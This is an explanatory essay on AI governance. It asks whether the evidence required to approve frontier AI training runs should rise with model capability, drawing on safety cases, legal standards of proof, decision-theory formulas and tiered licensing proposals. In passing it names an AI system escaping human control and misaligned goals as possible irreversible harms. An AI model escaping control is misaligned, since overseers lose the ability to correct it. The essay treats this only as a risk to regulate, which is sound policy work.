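# Standards of Proof That Rise with the Capability of Frontier AI Models

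## What does it mean for a standard of proof to rise with capability?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies make such a model through a training run, a very large computation that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the model until it does well at predicting text, writing code and many other tasks. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

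Frontier training runs are expensive and need long planning, so the decision to start one is a natural point for an outside check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how such a check might become stricter over time. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need advance approval, as some rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments already do. The run would not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough.

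Most public calls for licensing have focused on the release of a finished model. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to the US Senate about licensing and about risk assessments before deployment. But a model can do damage before its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that someone may steal it, or that its owner may use it internally without ever releasing it, and so suggests licensing development as well as deployment.

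A body that approved training runs could hold them all to one standard of proof, or it could sort them into capability tiers, ranked by what each planned model can be expected to do, and require stronger proof in the higher tiers. A cut-off is the point where one tier ends and the next begins. The gradient is how much the standard of proof rises from one tier to the next.

### What the developer would hand in

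The developer usually presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The railway, offshore oil and aerospace industries adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and fills them in for an imaginary model.

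The objectives state what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below 1 in 10 million. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that, if all true, show it is met. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even if someone tries to make it do so. The evidence supports the smaller claims and includes test results, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much it might improve after release. The scope sets the conditions under which the case applies. The hypothetical model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the public can reach it only through the company's servers, and the case lapses once the model has improved by more than a set margin.

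In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the evidence, taken together, shows that the outcome is acceptable, so a checklist of good practices, however long, would not count as a safety case.

Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example but allow that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. Feakins and colleagues think the AI literature has focused far too heavily on deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one step in showing that it is safe. If they are right, requiring a safety case for a training run is more reasonable than it may seem, since a proper safety case should have begun before the run anyway, though developers would still have to argue about a model that does not exist yet.

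### Standard of proof and burden of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the support for a claim must be before a decision-maker accepts it. The burden of proof determines who must supply that support and who loses if it falls short.

Courts have long used different standards of proof for different kinds of cases. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court had to decide how sure a court must be before it confines someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, and its opinion sets out three standards. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than false. This standard is called the balance of probabilities, or in America the preponderance of the evidence, and it divides the risk of a wrong decision about equally between the two sides. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so society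 takes on nearly all the risk of error. American courts use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, in some fraud and deportation cases.

The Court chose the middle standard for confinement. It thought a bare preponderance of the evidence was too weak when a person's liberty was at stake. It also thought psychiatrists might never be able to meet the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so people who badly needed treatment would go without. The justices acknowledged that nobody had properly studied whether jurors treat the three standards differently, and that the middle one was probably the hardest to understand. A tiered scheme for AI that relied on similar phrases would have the same problems.

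In a criminal trial, the state bears the burden of proof, and the high standard protects the accused. A developer seeking approval for a training run would bear the burden instead, and a high standard would protect everyone else, though it would also stop some runs that would have done no harm. Safety cases already work this way, since the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

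The burden and the standard of proof can change independently. A scheme could leave the burden on the developer in every tier and raise only the standard. Or it could let low-tier runs proceed unless the regulator showed a danger, and make developers prove safety only in higher tiers. People who say that "the burden of proof should rise" may mean either of these quite different policies.

### A claim about risk, and confidence in the claim

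With AI, the claim that needs proof is usually itself about a probability. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of some harm is below 1 in 1,000. The approving body must decide whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough, which depends on its risk limit, the greatest probability of that harm it will accept. It must also decide how sure it needs to be that the true figure is below 1 in 1,000. This required confidence is a second probability.

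*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can have 95% confidence in this one. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are. The forecaster could also have 95% confidence in a forecast that is itself a probability, such as "the chance of rain is below 10%".

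Older industries commonly set limits on risk, but they much less often state how confident one must be that the limit is met. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

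IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, has four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 of the times it is needed, and each higher level lowers both limits tenfold, as Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*. (The current edition does not allow AI in such functions.) But Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found in *Confidence* that the 1998 edition did not explicitly address how confident anyone must be that a system belongs in its level. Engineers still seemed to expect more confidence at the higher levels.

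The omission matters because doubt about a claim is itself a source of risk. Bloomfield and colleagues work out how much. Say an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the chance of failure is below y, and will commit to nothing further. In the worst case, the chance sits right at y if the claim is true, and failure is certain if the claim is false. The overall chance of failure is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

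If an assessor is 99% confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, the overall chance comes out at about 1.1%, eleven times the figure in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. To keep the overall chance at 1 in 1,000, the assessor could instead show with 99.91% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

Real assessors run into this even without worst-case assumptions. The same researchers asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three doubted it outright. The main group was about 90% confident that the system reached level 2, which means failing less than once in 100 demands. But when their remaining doubt was included in the average, the expected failure rate was 1 in 100, right at the limit for that level.

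A developer can also trade the strength of its safety claim against the confidence it can support. Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer may make a bold claim ("this system poses no cyber risk") and accept low confidence in it, or make a more modest claim that it can support better. An approving body that fixed a risk limit but no confidence level would leave that choice to the developer. Barrett and colleagues hold that the required confidence should rise with the severity of the possible harm, but in early 2025 they knew of no standard that set how much confidence frontier developers needed.

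### Evidence, reviewers and safeguards

A standard of proof can also rise by requiring a different kind of evidence at higher tiers. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. At the lowest, evaluators test whether the product functions as described, and at the highest they also verify its design with formal mathematical methods. For AI models, the evidence might range from test results to what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes as mechanistic evidence, which explains why a model behaves as it does.

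The other is the reviewer's independence. In the IEC 61508 table reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, an independent person can be enough at the lowest level, while higher levels call for an independent department and then an independent organisation.

Safeguards, such as security against theft or limits on who may use a model, reduce risk, while evidence only shows people how large the risk is. The two are easy to confuse because tiered schemes often raise them together, but either can rise without the other. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) warns that a higher Common Criteria level does not mean a more secure product, because two products may have quite different security features to begin with. The evaluation tests a product against its maker's claims, so a product with weak security can pass a very thorough evaluation if its maker claimed nothing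 stronger.

In AI the mismatch is usually the reverse, with safeguards that rise by tier and a standard of proof that is left unstated. For example, the version of Anthropic's safety policy reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) required a named security standard for models able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It also promised a case explaining how the company had brought the risks of misaligned goals down "to acceptable levels". The security standard is a fairly definite safeguard. The promised case was meant to supply the evidence, but the reviewers complained that the policy gave too little detail on how the company would demonstrate that the risks were acceptable.

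Companies have also raised safeguards because the evidence was inconclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections when it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This sensible precaution works like a burden of proof, since the stricter protections apply until somebody shows they are unnecessary. The standard of proof is how much evidence it would take to rule the capability out, and the phrase "could not rule out" does not specify that amount.

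### One planned model in two tiers

Suppose a company plans a run of 10^27 FLOP to train a model called Tern. The harm in question is a cyberattack that uses Tern and does more than $1 billion of damage within a year. At first the approving body expects Tern to add little to what attackers can already do, and puts the run in a low tier. Then smaller trial models turn out to be unexpectedly good at breaking into networks, and the body moves the run to a high tier. The company, the computers and the budget have not changed. Every entry in this table is invented.

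| | Tern in the low tier | Tern in the high tier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence required | 90% | 99% |
| Evidence | Tests of the company's previous model and a forecast of Tern's abilities | The same, plus trials in which skilled attackers try to defeat the safeguards |
| Reviewer | A separate team inside the company | An outside organisation |
| Safeguards | Ordinary company security | Security against foreign intelligence services, and tight limits on use inside the company |

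The company can argue in the low tier that Tern lacks the capability (an inability argument). In the high tier the body expects Tern to have it, so the company must instead argue that its safeguards will hold or that Tern will not misuse the capability.

Under the worst-case formula, a body can't treat the top two rows as interchangeable ways of being stricter, because raising confidence lowers the overall chance of harm far more than tightening the risk limit does. The low-tier figures give an overall chance of harm of 10.09%. Tightening the risk limit a hundredfold while leaving confidence at 90% lowers this only to about 10.00%. Raising confidence to 99% while keeping the original limit lowers it to 1.10%.

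That result depends on the very pessimistic assumption that harm is certain whenever the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the assessor is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they think it harder to defend. On that assumption, the low-tier figures give about a 1.1% chance of harm, and tightening the risk limit alone cuts this a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. A stricter risk limit therefore achieves almost nothing unless the body can trust that its assessors' errors are limited in size.

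## Why should a more capable model need stronger evidence?

The main argument is that a mistake about a more capable model would do more harm. An approving body can never be certain that a model will be safe, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept, and it makes sense to accept less when the potential harm is greater.

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) made this argument about science in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People want much more confidence before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before they accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

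Rudner also mentions the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, its scientists had to accept that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner asked what probability they had required, why they had not required a higher one, and whether anyone had consciously considered the question. A body that approved training runs would face the same kind of decision, though it could publish the probability it requires in advance.

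Some philosophers objected that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has already accepted the claim that the evidence supports 0.97. Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's starting point and argued that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. An approving body can't adopt Jeffrey's position, because it has to say yes or no. But it could divide the work, with technical assessors estimating the probability that a model is safe and officials deciding whether that probability is high enough. Rudner's reply still applies to the assessors, since reducing messy evidence to one number requires some judgments about what counts as enough.

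### Turning the argument into a formula

Rudner did not work out how fast the required confidence should rise with the stakes, but in 1968 the American legal scholar John Kaplan proposed a formula for criminal trials. Let P be the probability of guilt, Di the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The expected harm of convicting is (1 − P)Di, and the expected harm of acquitting is P × Dg. The juror should convict when convicting has the smaller expected harm, which happens when P is greater than 1/(1 + Dg/Di).

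Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), works through two cases. If convicting the innocent is ten times as bad as acquitting the guilty, the juror needs a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 91%, to convict. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability above one half is enough. So the same formula gives something like the criminal standard in the first case and the ordinary civil standard in the second.

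The same reasoning works for a training run. Let H be the loss from approving an unsafe model, B the gain lost by refusing a safe one, and P the probability that the model is safe. Approving has an expected loss of (1 − P)H, and refusing has an expected loss of PB. The body should approve when

(1 − P)H < PB, which rearranges to P > H/(H + B).

Only the ratio of H to B affects the answer. The table uses invented sums and holds the gain at $10 billion.

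| Loss from approving an unsafe model (H) | Gain lost by refusing a safe one (B) | H/B | P(safe) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $10 billion | 9 | 0.9 |
| $990 billion | $10 billion | 99 | 0.99 |
| $9,990 billion | $10 billion | 999 | 0.999 |

The doubt the body can accept falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 between the last two probabilities, even though they look almost the same. Each time the loss grows about tenfold, the acceptable doubt shrinks tenfold.

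P has to be the overall probability of safety, including all the assessors' doubts. The economist Talbot Page studied a similar problem in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (1983), which considers a court that is unsure how likely a chemical is to be toxic. The court could ask whether the probability of toxicity is "more likely than not" below some limit. Page found that this test tends to be too lax when the harm would be severe and the limit is therefore low, because the true probability can be far above a low limit but can't be far below it. Suppose assessors are 60% sure that a model's chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and 40% sure that it is 1 in 100. The model more likely than not meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 250, four times the limit.

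Lawyers have never agreed to put numbers like these into trials. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, argued that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in court, and that the methods would conflict with other important values even if they made verdicts more accurate. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars still disagree, after more than half a century, about how good or bad each trial outcome is, and even about which equations to use. An approving body shouldn't expect Kaplan's formula to give an exact figure for each tier. It is more useful for working out what has to change before the standard should rise.

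### What if the benefits grow too?

In the table, the loss grows about a hundredfold while the gain stays put. That is a big assumption, because more capable models should also be more useful. If H and B both grow by a factor of k, the required probability is

kH/(kH + kB) = H/(H + B),

which is where it started. A model that could do $9 trillion of harm or $1 trillion of good needs the same 0.9 as a model that could do $90 billion of harm or $10 billion of good. If the possible good were also $9 trillion, the required probability would drop to 0.5. It is therefore not enough to say that more capable models can do more harm. The harm has to grow faster than the benefit.

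The same question comes up in criminal law. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, the notes for a 2012 philosophy class, discusses whether the harm of letting a guilty person off rises along with the harm of convicting an innocent one. For many crimes it surely does. Both mistakes are worse, for example, when the crime is murder than when it is theft.

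In Ligertwood's example, a jury during a wave of burglaries might think it disastrous to free the real culprit, but not so terrible to convict an innocent, unemployed man with a criminal record. Kaplan's formula would then let the jury convict on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed. The AI version has the same weakness. If someone persuaded the approving body that a model's benefits were nine times its possible harm, the body would have to approve the model if it had more than a 10% chance of being safe. Developers would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the benefits.

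Harm may grow faster than B. One reason is that B includes only what a refusal loses. Page values a drug by how much better it is than the next best treatment, and by the same logic B leaves out what existing models can already do. A refusal may also be temporary, since the developer can come back with better evidence. If a model would be worth $1 trillion a year for ten years, a one-year refusal costs roughly $1 trillion, not $10 trillion. Another reason is that some of the harms that worry Koessler and colleagues, such as terrorists acquiring biological weapons or an AI system escaping human control, may be impossible to undo.

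These reasons have limits. Delaying a new medicine by a year can cause deaths, which are irreversible, and a developer that can never produce the evidence is refused permanently. If a rival would train a similar model anyway, refusing one company prevents less harm, which also lowers H. States in different positions may weigh H and B differently. H/B probably rises at the level of capability where a single failure could be catastrophic, but these arguments don't establish how quickly it rises, or that it rises at every step up to that level.

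Kaplan's formula also treats each decision on its own. The MIT notes list this as a concern about trials, where the effect of applying a rule repeatedly has to be considered. If a body approved 100 models, each with an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be 63%. The gains from the other models might well make up for the damage if society could recover from it, but there might be no later gains if it could not.

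### Should the standard stay fixed?

A rival view is that the standard of proof should stay the same in every case, even though serious cases will often need stronger evidence to meet it. English judges have developed this view in child protection cases.

*In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996) began when a girl said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her for years. A jury acquitted him of rape. The local council still asked a court to take her three younger sisters into care, relying only on her allegation. The trial judge was "more than a little suspicious" of the man but refused because the allegation had not been proved. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal by three votes to two.

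Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, held that the standard was the ordinary balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation. But serious wrongdoing is usually less common than minor wrongdoing, so showing that it probably happened usually takes stronger evidence. He saw the attraction of a standard that would rise with the gravity of the allegation and the consequences, but doubted that it would add much in practice and thought it might cause confusion.

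Lord Hoffmann, another of the Lords, gave an example that became the title of NZ Criminal Law's blog post *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008). It takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park, in London, was a lioness than to show that it was an Alsatian dog, even though the standard of proof in both cases is "more likely than not". Suppose the odds against a lioness are a million to one before anyone reports seeing it. A witness's report that is 1,000 times more probable if the lioness is there than if it isn't would be very good evidence, but it would still leave the odds at 1,000 to one against.

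Suppose a body always requires a 99% probability that an AI model is safe, which is odds of 99 to 1. If experience with similar models suggests odds of 9 to 1 that a new one is safe, the new evidence has to be only 11 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the model is so capable that the starting odds are even, the evidence has to be 99 times as probable, which makes it nine times as strong, even though the required probability of safety is the same.

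However, this works only if greater capability makes a model less likely to be safe to begin with. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), Baroness Hale warned that there is no necessary connection between how serious an event is and how probable it is. In the child protection cases, the rarity of terrible events made the council's task harder, because it had to prove that one had happened. If the same fixed standard applied to AI, that rarity would help a developer, who has to prove that no such event will happen. The developer could argue that because catastrophes almost never occur, it needs very little evidence to show that its model won't cause one. The body would have to answer that this history is a poor guide to a model with new and dangerous abilities.

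The Australian case *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938) shows why the two views are hard to separate. It was a divorce case that centered on an accusation of adultery. Justice Dixon said that whether a court should be satisfied depended partly on how serious the allegation was, how unlikely it was, and how grave the consequences were. Some legal writers took this to mean that the standard stays fixed and these factors only help a court work out what probably happened. Ligertwood disagreed, because what a court will do about adultery doesn't change how likely it is that someone committed it, so if the consequences count at all, they must change the standard.

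Ligertwood's logic seems right. The House of Lords in effect avoided the problem in *In re B*, where Baroness Hale said that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should affect the standard of proof. A body that approves AI models could hardly disregard the possible consequences, since they are the reason for having one.

English courts consider the gravity of a possible harm when they assess future risk. A court can take a child into care if the child is "likely" to suffer significant harm. Lord Nicholls read "likely" to mean a real possibility that the court can't sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the harm. A chance well below 50% can be enough. The House of Lords kept a fixed standard of proof for past events, but let the gravity of the harm affect how much future risk would justify intervening. Approving a training run is mostly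 a decision about the future, so the test for future harm is the better comparison.

The council's barrister objected that a rising standard would have the bizarre result of making children harder to protect when the suspected abuse was worse. The objection is strong when the person trying to prevent the harm bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't apply when the developer bears it.

Lord Nicholls's worry about confusion is fair, but the fixed standard also caused confusion. In 2003 a minister had to explain to Parliament that serious allegations needed "a higher standard of evidence" although the standard of proof had not changed (Hansard, 2003). Maclean and Hall (2008), in *The standard of proof in children cases*, wrote that since 1996 people had generally believed serious allegations had to meet an enhanced standard. The Lords rejected that belief in *In re B*. The following year, in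 *S-B (Children)* (2009), the UK Supreme Court had to overturn a decision because the trial judge had applied the wrong standard. A scheme that published a probability for each tier would at least avoid arguments about whether the standard had changed, though people would still argue about which tier a model belonged in.

### A fixed limit on expected harm

The simplest fixed standard for AI is probably a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The limit is the same for every model, so the allowed probability falls as the possible harm grows.

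The imaginary safety case by Buhl and colleagues required the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths or more to stay below 1 in 10 million. For an event with exactly 1,000 deaths, that works out at 0.0001 expected deaths a year. If a more capable model could kill a million people, the same expected harm would require a chance below 1 in 10 billion. A thousandfold greater harm needs a thousandfold lower probability. (Whether anyone could produce evidence for such a tiny figure is another matter.)

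Under the H/(H + B) rule, the body approves a model when the expected harm, (1 − P)H, is less than PB. When the body is nearly sure that the model is safe, P is close to 1, so the expected harm must be less than about B, the benefit. The fixed limit on expected harm therefore gives almost the same answers as long as the benefit doesn't change from one model to the next. So people who want a fixed limit and people who want a rising standard may disagree about very little. Both want a lower chance of disaster from a more dangerous model, but they disagree about whether a more useful model should be allowed more risk.

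The fixed limit is simple. Koessler and colleagues think that such limits could help companies spend their safety budgets consistently, and make it harder for them to decide after the fact that whatever risk they have found is acceptable. But a numerical limit also gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra precautions, and then rely on those capability thresholds in practice.

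### Capability is only a rough guide to danger

H measures harm, and the formula doesn't include capability. Koessler and colleagues call capability a better proxy for risk than the computation used in training, and easier to measure than risk itself. But it is still a proxy, and two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs inside a sealed laboratory and the other is open to any paying customer. The same skill at finding software flaws can help attackers break in and help defenders repair the flaws first.

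A standard of proof is easier to defend if it rises with the capabilities that could lead to a particular harm, rather than with general ability. Koessler and colleagues suggest mapping the steps that lead to a given harm and using the map to find the capabilities at which the risk would pass the limit. A body that instead raised its standard with every gain in general ability would sometimes be strict for no good reason, and it could miss a model that was unremarkable overall but unusually good at designing viruses.

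### What a high standard costs

Refusing a safe model also does harm, and a high standard means more such refusals. Page's analysis of a hypothetical drug gives a sense of how many. The drug gives pregnant women $300 million worth of relief from nausea but might cause birth defects costing $1 billion. If it is toxic, leaving it on sale does a net $700 million of damage, because women still get the relief. With H at $700 million and B at $300 million, the drug should stay on sale only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.7.

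Page then imagines 1,000 such drugs. Given the evidence, the probability of toxicity is 10% for 300 of them, 40% for 500, and 80% for the remaining 200. The first row of the table shows how many mistakes Page expects under the best rule. The other rows and all the losses follow from the same figures.

| Rule | Safe drugs banned | Toxic drugs left on sale | Total loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
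| Ban if toxicity is more than 30% likely | 340 | 30 | $123 billion |
| Ban if toxicity is more than 50% likely | 40 | 230 | $173 billion |
| Ban every drug | 610 | 0 | $183 billion |

Even the best rule bans 340 safe drugs to catch most of the toxic ones. A more relaxed rule does more damage overall, so those 340 bans alone don't show that the regulator is too cautious. Banning everything keeps all toxic drugs off the market but does the most damage of the three.

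The same can happen with lives in place of dollars. Suppose a safe model would speed up medical research and save 20,000 people who would otherwise die, while an unsafe one would kill 180,000. H/B is 9, so the required probability is 0.9. If the body insists on 0.99, it will turn down a model that is 95% likely to be safe. On average, refusing that model leads to 19,000 deaths and approving it leads to 9,000, so the extra caution kills 10,000 people. Few of their families would know that a different decision might have saved them, so the body would hear much less about this mistake than about a disaster it had allowed.

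This is a good argument against a standard that is high for every model, but a weaker one against a standard that rises only where H/B does. Barrett and colleagues note that requiring less confidence can let the developer of a less risky system stop its safety work sooner. If a body demanded 99.9% confidence for every model because the most dangerous ones needed it, it would reject many useful models whose failures society could easily survive.

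## Which proposals tie the evidence required to a model's tier?

Very few proposals do. Many sort models into tiers, but most of these attach stricter safeguards or a ban to the higher tiers and leave open how much evidence a developer would need. The clearest exception is a 2023 table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The table has four AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the first three based on a classification by Anthropic.

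| Level | What puts a model there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 FLOP; a much higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | A national authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
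| ASL-4 | 10^27 FLOP; potential to lead to AI that does all economically valuable mental work as well as experts | An international agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its specifications |

At ASL-2, the authorities do most of the assessment. Their auditors red-team the model, which means attacking it to find out what people could make it do, both from the outside, as a customer might, and with access to its inner workings. The auditors have no fixed limit for deciding when the problems they find are unacceptable.

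ASL-3 introduces a risk limit and puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must submit an assessment that gives an upper bound on the risk of major harm. The authorities in every country where people can use the model decide whether to accept the assessment.

At ASL-4, the required evidence changes to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The specification covers cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and robustness to malicious use. Whether anyone could produce such a proof is a separate question. A single international agency also replaces national authorities as the reviewer, so the developer could, oddly, need fewer approvals than at ASL-3.

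No level specifies the required confidence, which is a serious gap at ASL-3. Uncertainty about an estimate adds to the risk, so two countries could set the same limit but accept very different amounts of risk if they required different degrees of confidence.

Anyone who wants to approve training runs faces a bigger gap. Tern, the imaginary model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train, would be an ASL-4 system. Its developer could train it with an approved plan and would need the proof only before deployment, which would be too late if someone stole the model between training and release. The plan is mostly a promise of safeguards, and the only change in the training column between ASL-3 and ASL-4 is who approves it.

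The capability descriptions give a rough reason for the lower steps, since the potential harm rises from negligible to minor to major. The table doesn't explain the compute figures, or why a run ten times larger should need a mathematical proof instead of a risk estimate.

### From proof to prohibition

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, published a new version of the scheme in 2025 in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. It sorts models mainly by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the real world with little human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, as GPT-4 can. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. Aguirre's examples include AlphaFold, which predicts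 the shapes of proteins.

| Tier | What puts a model there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
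| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets a list of specifications |
| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The biggest change is at the top of the scale. Under the 2023 table, a developer with a flawless proof could deploy a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, whereas Aguirre's tiers would bar the training run until states had agreed to lift the cap. RT-3 keeps nearly the same specifications as ASL-4, including the kill switch, but requires a safety case instead of a formal proof, and a national authority approves the plan.

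Aguirre sketches an international agreement in which an agency could raise the cap if it judged this safe, at "say the level of provable safety guarantees". The strictest standard now applies to raising the cap rather than to any particular run. That is probably harder to meet, because a higher cap would allow many models at once, and a proof about one model may not hold for the next.

Aguirre also added a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on the computation used to run a model, roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips can do at full speed. The 2023 table had no such limit, so a developer could train a modest model and then make it much more powerful by running it on a vast number of chips.

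Sorting models by their number of strengths has some strange results. Aguirre lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in RT-2, where its developer would have to register the training run and later show that the risk of major harm was below the authorised level. But a model that only designed viruses, as well as the best virologists do, might be strong in intelligence alone. That would put it in RT-1, which has no requirements before training. Its developer might need a safety case before deployment, but someone could steal the model before then.

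As in the earlier table, no tier has a figure for the risk limit or for confidence. The wording changes from a safety case "bounding" the risk in RT-2 to one "guaranteeing" that the risk is bounded in RT-3. This seems to demand more confidence, but two regulators could easily disagree about what it requires. The appendix defines the three properties with some care but doesn't explain why the steps fall where they do.

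Aguirre also proposes a liability rule that would reward evidence without requiring it in advance. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm their models did even if nobody had been careless. They could return to ordinary liability by claiming an exemption. Credible estimates of a model's computation would be enough to show that it was small enough to qualify, but a developer claiming that a powerful model was safe would need an approved safety case.

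Under this system, a company's incentive to gather evidence would grow with the damage its model could do, but only up to the amount the company could pay. A company bankrupted by $1 trillion of damage would lose no more if its model caused $10 trillion. Liability is therefore weakest for the disasters that a high standard of proof is supposed to prevent.

### Three licences for three activities

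ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, into regulators. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a "three-tiered licensing system", but the tiers are three kinds of activity rather than levels of model, and a single model could involve all three.

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP and would have to submit detailed plans for reducing the risks, including shutdown procedures. A data centre capable of more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. Anyone who built a product on a licensed model would need an application licence. Capability matters only for this last licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly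 more capable. Such an increase would trigger a review, but it has no stated effect on how much evidence the reviewer needs.

ControlAI would require a safety case for every AI system, including those below its compute thresholds. It would prohibit any AI without "robust arguments" that the system won't use dangerous capabilities. This is close to the fixed standard that English judges adopted in child protection cases. A frontier developer would have to do far more work to meet it than the maker of a weak chatbot, who could give a short argument that the model lacks those capabilities. ControlAI doesn't explain how robust an argument must be, or why training licences should start at 10^25 FLOP.

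### Treaties that change who may train

Several draft treaties would restrict who may train more dangerous models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would start regulating at a set amount of training computation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set this threshold at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, and Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24. The campaign group PauseAI set it at 10^25 and included other criteria, such as whether developers expect the model to surpass GPT-4.

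Some proposals reserve larger training runs for an international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil, in a paper separate from their treaty, would do this above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge would do it above 10^23, where regulation also begins, and would ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues use levels of risk instead of computation. Under their plan, a joint laboratory would develop any model whose risk was more than "tolerable", but nobody could develop one whose risk was "unacceptable" until adequate safety and control methods existed.

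A company that crossed one of these lines couldn't win approval with better evidence. The argument for this is that companies and countries in a race have reasons to neglect safety, and a joint laboratory might have fewer. But an international laboratory could still train an unsafe model, so it would have to decide how sure it must be that a model is safe before starting a training run. Being the only body allowed to train such models might also make it overconfident.

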